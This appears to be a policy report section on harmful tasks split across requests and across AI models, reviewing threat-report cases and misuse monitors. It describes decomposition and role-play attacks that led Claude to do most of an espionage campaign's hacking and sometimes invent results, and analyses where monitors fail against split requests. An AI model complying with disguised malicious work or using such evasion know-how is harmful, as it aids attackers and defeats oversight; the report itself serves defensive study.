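Criminals and government-linked groups have split harmful work into innocent-looking requests to one model, and some have used several companies' models in the same operation. None of the cases below establishes that a strong model did the harmless parts of a job while a weak one did the malicious parts. Most of the evidence comes from threat reports, which AI companies publish about users they have caught and banned.

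### Splitting work into requests to one model

The most detailed example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group's system divided each attack into small technical tasks for separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the agents had no access to the larger plan. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work, so the group had to check its output.

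Splitting the work was not enough to get Claude to cooperate. The operators also claimed to work for legitimate security companies testing defences, and Anthropic calls this role-play the key to persuading Claude. Claude then carried out the break-ins and sorted the stolen data, so the strong model did malicious work as well as harmless work. In 2026, Brown and colleagues used the campaign as their main example of misuse spread over separate conversations. The evidence supports that description but does not show that a weak model played any part.

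Job fraud is a simpler example. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned over several suspected schemes to get hired by deception. Brown and colleagues treat a scheme of this kind as split misuse because the aim was to get a remote job under a false identity, but the requests were for things like cover letters and interview answers. The malicious part was lying about who was applying, which a person can do without a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) reported a North Korean employment scheme among Claude's users. Both companies found the same type of fraud, though not necessarily by the same people.

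The third case is a vehicle explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, which killed one person and injured seven. Brown and colleagues cite news reports that the perpetrator had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. They present this as a harmful task broken into questions that each seem harmless. The questions fit that description, but the perpetrator may simply have asked about each thing as it came up. The account doesn't show that ChatGPT had refused a more direct question, or that a second model was involved. It is also unclear how much the answers contributed, since a search engine could probably have supplied some of them.

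A case reported in October 2025 provides better evidence that refusals led to splitting. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes Russian-speaking users with apparent links to criminal groups. ChatGPT refused their direct requests for malicious software, so they asked for pieces of code that also had legitimate uses and probably assembled them elsewhere, where OpenAI could not see. A weak model might have helped them assemble the code, but they may not have needed one, because many of their requests required deep knowledge of Windows. OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT gave them abilities they could not have got from public sources.

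### Using several companies' models

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was increasingly disrupting groups that appeared to use more than one AI model. People use more than one model for several reasons, many of them unrelated to refusals.

One reason people combine models is that different models produce different kinds of output. A Russian influence operation called Stop News used ChatGPT to write video scripts, along with prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. ChatGPT wrote the propaganda itself, so the work was split by type of output rather than into harmless and malicious parts. The operation's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI saw no sign that the videos had a wider effect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar operation in Bangladesh, where one person used Claude to write at least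 300 false news stories and 1,500 image prompts. Claude could not generate images, so Anthropic thinks the prompts probably went to other companies' models.

Another reason to use several models is to get a second opinion. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic reports that the activist's agents vetted findings from different AI models. But Claude also helped develop the attack method, so again the strong model did malicious work.

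People may also change providers after a ban. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation that OpenAI linked to a group it had disrupted the year before. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) took this as a sign that the group was using both companies' tools, but the dates would also fit the group moving to Claude after losing its ChatGPT accounts. Either way, both companies' models had safeguards, so this is not a pairing of a strong model with an unaligned one.

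A group of Chinese-language users came closer to such a pairing. They used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and work on malicious software, and also researched how to automate more of the work with a model from DeepSeek, which publishes open-weight models. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead or, if so, which model they used.

### The closest case to a strong and a weak model

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who, in mid-October 2025, asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

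The user's other reports mentioned AI models running on local machines. One claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models. OpenAI could not confirm this.

ChatGPT, a strong model, refused the malicious work and later did some editing, and the people involved may have had weaker models that would comply. But this differs from the strict case in three ways. First, there is no evidence that a local model did the planning that ChatGPT had refused. The user had already sketched a plan with six elements, and the wider effort had at least hundreds of staff, so people could have done the rest. Second, ChatGPT edited a report on work already under way, and OpenAI does not suggest that the editing solved a hard problem for the campaign. Third, the report was openly about a covert operation, so the request was not harmless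 in the way a request for an ordinary computer program is.

The campaign also seems to have achieved little. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each, and its most-viewed image on the art site Pixiv had 108.

To establish the strict case, investigators would need records of harmless requests to the strong model that produced something useful, and records from the person's own machine of the weak model using those answers for the malicious part. They would also need some sign that the weak model could not have managed alone. Police might find all this on a seized computer, but the provider of the strong model normally could not.

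### Why threat reports are hard to interpret

A company can study only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) argues that AI companies have a unique view because some users bring them several stages of an operation. A company sees less when a user takes some of those stages to another model. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the espionage group's use of Claude, although it thought the case probably reflected how people misuse other leading models too.

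Sharing information can sometimes help companies detect misuse that each would miss alone. Anthropic found an influence operation in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about banned users returning to its platform. But if the second model runs on a private machine, no other company has logs of its use to share. OpenAI knew about the local models in the Takaichi case only because the user wrote about them to ChatGPT. If the user had been more careful, OpenAI would have seen only what looked like an ordinary editing job.

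The cases that companies find are also not a random sample. An Anthropic analysis of misuse in cyberattacks covers 832 accounts, all of which the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The analysis leaves out anyone whose requests looked harmless enough to escape notice, so the better someone divides the work, the less likely their account is to be included. OpenAI says that a meaningful share of the threat activity it sees consists of requests, such as translating text or changing code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

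Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. The share of these cases that involve a second model therefore wouldn't show how common such cases are among all misuse. A company may also prefer to publish cases it can present as solved, and Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that harm done through innocent requests may have no fix.

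How much a year without public reports tells us about the number of operations depends on how likely each one is to be detected and reported. Suppose, as an invented example, that each operation pairing a strong model with a weak one has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in a public report. The chance of a year without reports would be about 98% (0.999²⁰) with 20 operations and about 82% with 200, so the absence of reports would hardly help anyone tell the two situations apart. If each operation instead had a one in 20 chance of being reported, the chance of a year without reports would be about 36% with 20 operations and almost zero with 200.

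Nobody knows how likely a real case is to be detected. The chance is probably low when one of the models runs privately, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. The laboratory results show that the method can work on some tasks, but not how many people have tried it.

### Are other methods easier?

Confirmed cases may also be lacking because people who want to do harm have easier options. Several persuaded a strong model to do the whole job, which left them little reason to install a weak one. The espionage group lied about who it was. Anthropic reports that when Claude refused some requests from a company selling an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia, the company negotiated milder wording and kept building.

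This may change as safeguards improve. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the period covered by its September 2026 report, and it says Mythos's safeguards greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models instead. If direct misuse becomes difficult on every strong model, splitting the work will become more attractive. The biology experiment by Brown and colleagues gives a hint of this, since the basic pairing beat the best jailbreak only on GPT-5.

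An open-weight model is another alternative if it can do the whole job. People can also do much of the work themselves. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help, which suggests that its organizers did not depend on a strong model for planning.

The published cases fit this explanation well, but the way companies find them probably makes the explanation look stronger than it is. A provider has several chances to notice someone who asks for something malicious, gets a refusal and tries again with different wording, but far fewer to notice someone who sends only the harmless parts. Threat reports would therefore contain mostly direct misuse even if a fair number of people were pairing a strong model with a weak one.

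## Can a provider detect misuse when it sees only the harmless half?

Providers can detect some harmful work that is split between models, especially when they compare many related requests. In published tests, though, monitors missed part of the misuse, stopped honest users, or did both.

The provider of the strong model sees each request, the model's reply, which account sent the request, and when. If the model works as an agent, the provider can also see how it uses tools. The provider does not see the weak model on the person's own machine, the original task, or what the person does with the answers.

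A monitor is a system that checks a provider's traffic for signs of misuse and may block a request, suspend an account or alert a human reviewer. The simplest monitors check each request alone. Stateful monitoring checks requests together with earlier ones, from the same account or from many accounts.

### Single requests

In 2025, Brown and colleagues measured how well a classifier could recognise one piece of a harmful task. They used Qwen2.5-7B to split two sets of questions into sub-questions. One set contained the questions that strong models refused, and the other contained ordinary WMDP questions that strong models answer. Llama Guard 3 8B, a small safety classifier from Meta, then had to identify which set each sub-question came from. The researchers ran the same test with jailbreak prompts.

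They reported the results as AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Classifier | Split questions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| After further training | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The same model wrote all the examples in the same way, and the further training used a fifth of them. A provider facing an unfamiliar method would have no such examples to train on. Even with this training, the classifier separated split questions only slightly better than it had separated jailbreaks without it.

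AUC does not measure how much misuse a provider could catch while disturbing few honest users. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless requests both follow bell curves of the same width, and the provider is willing to flag 1% of harmless requests. A classifier with an AUC of 0.60 would catch only 2% to 3% of harmful requests, one with an AUC of 0.76 about 9%, and one with an AUC of 0.89 about 28%.

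The test was difficult because both sets of questions concerned hazardous subjects. Most of a provider's real traffic does not involve such subjects and is easier to recognize as harmless. But honest researchers also ask about hazardous subjects, and they are the people a provider most needs to tell apart from attackers.

### One user's history

A user's requests may reveal more together than any one does alone. Brown and colleagues therefore built a monitor that keeps the 30 most suspicious requests from each user. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the stored ones, from most to least suspicious, and decides whether the user is trying to do harm. If so, the provider refuses the user's later requests. The check takes fairly little compute because it needs only one extra call to a model.

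The researchers tested this on simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier requests. The improvement depended on which model read the stored requests:

| Judge | AUC for single requests | AUC for user histories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, after further training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The small classifier had learned to recognise suspicious requests, but it gained little from seeing 30 requests at once. The larger model was worse at judging single requests but much better at finding a pattern. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.86 corresponds to catching about 21% of harmful users while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Brown and colleagues also found that attackers who adapted to the monitor could considerably increase its false alarms.

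The method assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to one account. Kothamasu and colleagues point out that someone may use several accounts, or different models for different parts of the work. Brown and colleagues reply that extra accounts require money and effort and may look unusual. They also cite the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by finding and banning the accounts involved. That case shows that action against accounts can work, although Anthropic did not say how the group had divided its requests among the accounts.

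### Patterns across accounts

Brown and colleagues built a monitor in 2026 that compares requests from different accounts while the models are still working. They tested it on the pair described earlier, in which gpt-oss-120b directs several gpt-5.2 agents through a security exercise. The monitor had access only to what the gpt-5.2 agents did, as a strong model's provider would. Since gpt-5.2 does not normally refuse such exercises, the researchers instructed the monitor to treat them as forbidden.

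An ordinary monitor read one agent's conversation at a time. At modest rates of false alarms, it caught nearly every attack that split the work within a single conversation but only about 20% of those spread over separate ones. The spread-out attacks could also take more than twice as many actions before the monitor detected them.

The new monitor handles each request in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
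2. Another model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system adds the request to the group with the closest average embedding, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
3. Each group keeps a list of its most suspicious requests, without duplicates.
4. A language model reviews the request alongside related ones from the group and decides whether to allow it. This happens only if the request is fairly suspicious by itself or the group has collected enough suspicious requests from different conversations.

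Suppose the provider refuses any request that scores above 0.9 and reviews a group of requests when its five highest scores total at least 2.5. Five requests that score 0.5 each would pass a monitor that checks each request separately, but together they would trigger a review.

The second step makes the method fast enough for live use. The system compares a new request only with each group's average, because comparing it with every earlier request would take too long. Few requests reach the slower review, and the added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic. The monitor detected attacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor.

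The researchers hid the attacks among harmless conversations, mostly records of coding agents and web chats. The table compares the two monitors when harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 10 to 1 and by 100 to 1. An attack counts as caught if the monitor blocks at least one harmful request in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly stopped |
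|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The cross-account monitor kept its advantage in the larger stream, but it stopped a larger share of harmless conversations. In the smaller stream, it caught at most 87.2% of attacks while stopping 3.09% of harmless conversations. In the larger one, it caught 85.0% of attacks while stopping 4.30% of harmless conversations, or about 1,170 out of 27,200. Even a ratio of 100 harmless conversations to each attack probably makes the monitor look better than it would in practice, because real attacks are likely to be much rarer.

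Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked, and the researchers used the weaknesses they exposed to improve it. The monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, which it was not designed to do. Brown and colleagues say the monitor does not solve the problem, because a determined attacker who adapts to it can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

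### Monitoring without account data

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) went further and assumed that the provider knows nothing about who sent a request, so its system has to find related requests from the text alone. It uses two encoders, models that produce embeddings. One places texts close together if they mean nearly the same thing. The researchers trained the other to place requests close together if they came from the same harmful task, even when their subjects seem unrelated.

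If a new request is nearly identical to an earlier one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the new request if the second encoder places that request close enough to any earlier one. The first encoder is meant to prevent false alarms when many people ask the same harmless question.

The researchers built a collection of 3.62 million requests, including the pieces of about 8,700 harmful tasks. TwinGate blocked at least one piece in more than 76% of the test set's harmful tasks and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one version of the test, the first block came on average at request 2.65, so the attacker had typically received one or two answers by then. Requiring three similar earlier requests before blocking, instead of one, gave the system more evidence but cut the share of detected tasks from 77% to 51%.

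Even a false-alarm rate of 0.2% adds up because it applies to every request. If the errors were independent, someone who sent 500 harmless requests would have about a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block. Losing one answer is much less serious than losing an account, so this rate isn't directly comparable to the rate at which another monitor flags users.

### What other benchmarks measure

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. The three main monitors had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.96 on tasks that a user had broken into harmless-looking steps. These scores are much higher than those Brown and colleagues reported in 2025, but detection was easier because a single agent did the whole task, including the harmful part, and most of the monitors could read the entire conversation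 up to that point.

The benchmark also tested whether monitors raised alarms at the right time. Pramod and colleagues marked a "harm window" in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carried out the user's overall goal. A monitor received credit only if its first alarm fell within this window. Even monitors that judged the agent's actions, rather than the wording of the requests, received credit in only 33% to 50% of the harmful transcripts.

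Most mistimed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps, which suggests that the monitors often reacted to material that could also appear in honest work. The low timing scores do not mean that the attacks would have succeeded, because an early alarm can still prevent harm. But when two models share the job, the strong model may do only preparatory steps, and its provider would then never see the harm window open.

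*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors of misbehaviour by a single model. The monitors that missed fewer cases tended to raise more false alarms. It did not test pairs of models, but a provider monitoring for split work has to make the same trade-off.

### When attackers are rare

Suppose a provider has a million users, of whom 10 are attackers. A monitor that catches 80% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 8 attackers and about 10,000 innocent users. About one flagged user in 1,250 would be an attacker. At ten minutes per case, human review would take nearly 1,700 hours.

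The next table keeps the 80% catch rate and changes only the rate of false alarms.

| Innocent users wrongly flagged | Attackers found | Innocent people flagged | Attackers among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 100,000 | 0.008% |
| 1% | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 0.001% | 8 | 10 | 44% |

A provider that makes its monitor less sensitive to reduce false alarms will also catch fewer attackers. Pramod and colleagues measured how much their monitors caught while limiting false alarms to 10%. They applied this limit to transcripts rather than users, but it would still allow an enormous number of false alarms at a large service.

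A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it confirms 80% of the flagged attackers and clears 99% of the flagged innocent people. About 6 attackers and 100 innocent people remain, few enough for careful human review. This is a good reason to escalate suspicious cases, as the cross-account monitor does. The benefit shrinks if both checks use the same text and flag the same innocent requests.

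The rarity of attackers is less of a problem when wrongly flagging someone does little harm. A provider might reasonably run another automated check on 10,000 people to find 8 attackers, but suspending all their accounts would be hard to justify.

### Two situations that look the same

Better classifiers can reduce the errors described so far, but *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that one limit would remain even if a provider understood every request perfectly. Its lead author, Bowen Sun, also led the work on TwinGate.

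Three accounts might each ask for a different harmless piece of code. They could belong to one person who combines the pieces into a harmful program, or to three strangers who each use their piece for honest work. If the requests, accounts and times are identical in both cases, a monitor that relies only on them must make the same decisions in both. Allowing all three requests lets the attack succeed in the first case, while blocking any of them turns away an honest person in the second.

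The two worlds differ only in who ends up with the answers. Sun and colleagues prove that the limit also applies to anything the provider computes from the same requests, including suspicion scores and draft answers.

The argument rules out certainty, but a provider can still act on probabilities. If honest people almost never ask for one of the pieces, three strangers are unlikely to request all three by chance, and blocking the rare piece harms few people. Sun and colleagues turn this into a formula. For a single task, let *d* be the number of honest requests for whichever piece honest people request least, and *B* the average number of honest requests that the provider blocks. If the attacker gets one attempt and nothing distinguishes that request from the honest ones for the same piece, then

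lowest possible attack success rate = 1 − *B*/*d*

for *B* up to *d*. If 20 honest people ask for the least requested piece, the attacker's request is one of 21 that look equally innocent. To stop the attack every time, the provider has to block all 21 and turn away 20 honest people. To stop it half the time, it has to turn away 10 on average.

The provider needs to block fewer honest requests if it can recognise the honest users, for instance because the same people regularly ask for the same thing. In the researchers' data, complete protection against a single attempt required blocking 17.5% of the matching honest requests when every user looked new, but less than 1% when the honest users were easy to recognise. That advantage largely disappears against attackers who adapt.

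Sun and colleagues paired a weak model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that no longer refuses requests, with a strong one, a commercial service with safeguards. They kept only programming tasks that commercial models refused, that the weak model could not complete alone, and that the pair could complete together.

Ten policies, including adapted versions of TwinGate and the cross-account monitor, were tested on 91 such tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. None stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1% of harmless requests that matched a piece of an attack and at most 0.5% of unrelated harmless requests.

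The matching requests help explain why TwinGate did so much better in its own test, where most of the harmless requests came from general collections of questions and instructions. Here, thousands of the harmless requests were for exactly what the attacker needed. Neither mixture came from a real service. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they had to construct their traffic because public data does not show who combines answers.

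According to Sun and colleagues, a provider can do better only with evidence from outside the requests. This could be a user's reputation or payment record, trustworthy information about how someone used the answers, or a reliable way to tell that several accounts belong to one person. A provider could also limit what people can combine, for example by letting a model's code run only in a restricted environment.

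### The cost to privacy

All stateful monitoring requires the provider to keep some record of what people ask. The 30-request store holds each user's most suspicious-looking requests, which may look worse when separated from the rest. For example, a biology teacher's store might contain all their questions about pathogens but not the lesson plans that explain why they asked.

Comparing accounts intrudes in a different way, because a language model reads extracts from several customers' conversations together. A provider may then refuse someone's request partly because of what strangers asked. TwinGate needs no account data, which protects people's identities better, but it keeps an embedding of every request. Sun and colleagues recommend account links, which would tell the provider more about its users. Their options also include credentials that prove something about a person without revealing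 who they are, which could limit what the provider learns.

Pramod and colleagues call monitors a surveillance mechanism and warn against treating high AUCs as proof that a monitor is ready to block real users. They also tested monitors on conversations in which the agent refused as soon as a harmful step came up, so no harm followed. Most of the models they tried as monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations when judging the agent's actions. In a real service, such flags could lead staff to read private conversations even though the model had already refused to help.

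A provider can reduce the intrusion by monitoring only the most dangerous subjects. If 20,000 of its million users ask about such a subject, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of the people it checks would flag about 200 innocent people, compared with 10,000 if it checked everyone. Many of those 200 would probably be scientists and security researchers, whose honest work most resembles the harmless half of an attack.

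## What else could reduce the risk?

A provider that has checked who its users are can offer sensitive help to people it has approved and withhold it from everyone else, so it does not have to judge every request by its wording alone. Other measures include making the weak model less useful, testing models together, and protecting the targets of an attack.

A pair of models succeeds at the rate *sv*, where *s* is the strong model's success rate on the hard part and *v* is the weak model's success rate on the malicious part. Restricting access to the strong model lowers *s* for people the provider has not approved. Removing hazardous knowledge from the weak model lowers *v*. Fixing a security flaw lowers the chance that a working attack program does damage, though it doesn't change *s* or *v*.

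### Vetted access to the strong model

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) reported that OpenAI was relying more on verifying users and less on limiting its models. The company planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams access to a more permissive model once they passed its checks.

OpenAI tightened this approach for GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined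 to name the organisations.

Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, has two levels of vetted access. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, such as reviewing code and responding to incidents, and Daybreak Red is for vulnerability research and authorised attacks on a customer's own systems. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes controls including identity checks, legal attestations and monitoring. Since September, individual users have also needed a physical security key, which makes an approved account harder to steal.

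OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced cyber work, such as building an attack from several flaws.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The figures measure how much more the models will do for approved users, not how much misuse the vetting prevents. Measuring prevented misuse would require knowing how many attackers fail the checks and what they do instead.

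Vetting also limits access only to the abilities that a provider restricts. If the hard part of a task is developing an exploit, an unapproved person may get little help with it. In the invented example from the start of the report, *s* is 90% and the pair succeeds 72% of the time. If restricted access cut *s* to 30%, the pair would succeed 24% of the time and the misuse uplift would fall from 68 points to 20. But if the hard part is writing an ordinary program, as in the 2024 code task, *s* would stay at 90%, because any customer can ask for such a program.

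According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI can then withhold some harmless-looking help from suspected attackers without withholding it from everyone. However, it has to flag the right people, which is difficult if they send only unremarkable requests. Astra also refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but those tests cover requests for forbidden help, not harmless-looking ones.

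Identity checks can support monitoring too, by providing the links between accounts that Sun and colleagues recommend.

Much of the burden of safeguards falls on honest users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to disrupt users more at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that they might interrupt work not obviously related to cybersecurity. As of the end of November 2026, OpenAI was reducing refusals on its newer GPT-6.2 Astra only for customers with Daybreak Red, an access level individuals could not apply for.

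Some security researchers object that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Their objection is strongest where open-weight models can already do the work. Where those models lag behind, restricted access gives approved defenders a head start but doesn't help defenders who fail to qualify.

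### Removing knowledge from the weak model

Any lasting protection for an open-weight model has to be in the model itself. One approach is to leave hazardous material out of the training data so the model never learns it.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides the best-known evidence for this approach. In that study, filtering dual-use material out of a language model's training data lowered the model's performance on dual-use questions. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that undoing that protection takes up to 10,000 steps of further training, on 305 million tokens. It describes strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, requiring orders of magnitude more computation to undo than safeguards added after the main training. Undoing it still takes little computation compared with training a capable model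 from scratch.

The same paper tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data worsened performance mainly on tasks involving viruses, especially in larger models. That is encouraging for safety, but a vaccine researcher may need the abilities that filtering weakens.

It is less certain why filtered models resist further training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-examined the models from *Deep Ignorance* in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that the missing information does not by itself explain the resistance and cannot guarantee slow recovery. In their experiments, the filtered model's advantage could disappear. Those runs were much shorter than 10,000 steps, so they do not show how a longer attempt would go, but they are a good reason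 not to treat the earlier figure as a guarantee.

Filtering would have a limit even if nobody could undo it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies while it is working. A strong model could supply this information, although a well-safeguarded one should refuse. Filtering and refusal therefore support each other when a task needs hazardous knowledge, because the strong model withholds the knowledge that the weak model lacks.

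Filtering reduces the risk much less when the malicious part requires only general skill. A model that can edit programs can probably add a flaw to one, and removing that ability would make the model useless for programming. A person can also choose an older, unfiltered model. If an older model does the malicious part 80% of the time and a new filtered model does it 10% of the time, the person can still use the older one. Filtering new releases protects mainly against abilities that older models lack.

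### Safeguards that resist modification

Developers can also try to make a trained model's safeguards hard to remove, but the evidence that this works is weaker. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that current safeguards of this kind improve a model's basic safety but leave the harmful knowledge from its original training in place. Tse and colleagues report that a little further training often defeats methods meant to make models refuse or forget. They also warn that the usual tests can overstate how durable such safeguards are.

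A model that never learned a skill is safer than one that has been trained not to show it. Some researchers have tried to confine selected abilities to separate modules during training, so that a developer could publish the model without those modules. According to Tse and colleagues, this has worked only at small scale. They also describe methods that would let a model run only after an authorised decryption step, but nobody has demonstrated these methods on a leading model.

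Safeguards that are easy to remove still prevent accidents and deter people who lack the skill or determination to disable them. But they do little to stop people from splitting harmful work between models, because one skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

### Tests before an open-weight release

Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the most dangerous abilities that a well-resourced person could extract from it. They say testers should modify the model as such a person might, with full access to its parameters. They argue that an ability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because the developer cannot restrict access to the weights after releasing them.

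Their list of modifications includes further training, editing the parameters and merging models, but not consulting a stronger model during a task. Testers could include this by giving the modified model a set of harmful tasks both with and without a safeguarded strong model to consult, while keeping the supporting software the same. They could also train the modified model on a strong model's harmless outputs, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did.

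Such tests cannot include strong models that do not exist yet. Testers could get some idea of the future risk by having human experts answer the weak model's harmless questions. If the weak model failed even with the experts' answers, a better strong model would probably not help it much. If it succeeded, the developer would know that the risk could rise after release without any change to the weak model.

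Staged release leaves time for these tests while the developer can still act on the results. Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models and co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released GLM-5.3 this way. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then other users got access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the parameters only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging delays honest users who need to run the model privately. It also cannot help once the parameters are public, so its value depends on the developer being willing to postpone or cancel the last stage.

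### Joint testing and shared information

A strong model's provider is well placed to run the joint tests that Jones and colleagues recommend, because it can download any open-weight model and run it alongside its own. An open-weight developer can buy access to the strong model but cannot inspect its safeguards or switch them off. Government institutes and other outside testers could compare several companies' models under the same conditions.

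The number of tasks needed depends on how small a gain the testers want to detect. Suppose they give separate sets of tasks to the weak model and the pair, and want an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the success rates are 3% and 42%, fewer than 20 tasks for each would be enough. If the rates are 25% and 30%, they would need about 1,250 for each. Giving both the same tasks can reduce these numbers, but a test that finds no clear gain may still have been too small to detect one.

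Testers also have to decide when to repeat their tests. Tse and colleagues call for new tests after a material change in a model's training data, architecture, tools or manner of release. For pairs, the release of a much better weak model should also prompt a new test of the strong one, even if the strong model's developer has changed nothing. The main drawback of such testing is that a detailed report of a successful pairing could serve as instructions, so testers may have to publish the success rates and keep the method confidential.

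Providers can also share what they learn about misuse. Tse and colleagues suggest that signs of abuse on closed services could help open-weight developers infer how people misuse models they cannot monitor. They also propose shared systems for early warnings and incident response. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common way to rate jailbreaks. This would help them compare attacks on their safeguards, but a harmful task split between models may not involve a jailbreak.

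Even when the weak model runs privately, the strong model's provider can warn other companies about suspicious accounts and methods. But sharing customers' requests would intrude on their privacy, and a mistaken warning could make an honest person lose access to several services at once.

### Defences that work whichever model someone used

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most defences against misuse should be outside the models, where attackers use what the models produce. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses are their main examples. A scanner that blocks a dangerous attachment works the same way whether a person, one model or several models wrote the email. Splitting the work helps the attacker produce the attachment, but it helps the attachment get past the scanner only if it also makes the attachment harder to recognise.

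Code-hosting platforms can apply the same principle by scanning programs that people upload and removing malicious ones before others download them. The scanner may also block legitimate security tools, and it cannot check a program that an attacker sends directly to a victim or runs from a private machine. Filters for sexual images and disinformation have the same gap, since they cannot stop someone from using an image for blackmail in a private message.

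People can modify an open-weight model and upload the new version to a hosting platform. Tse and colleagues report that such versions do not reliably keep the original's restrictions on use. The platform can remove a version it recognises as dangerous, which makes that version harder to find, but it cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded.

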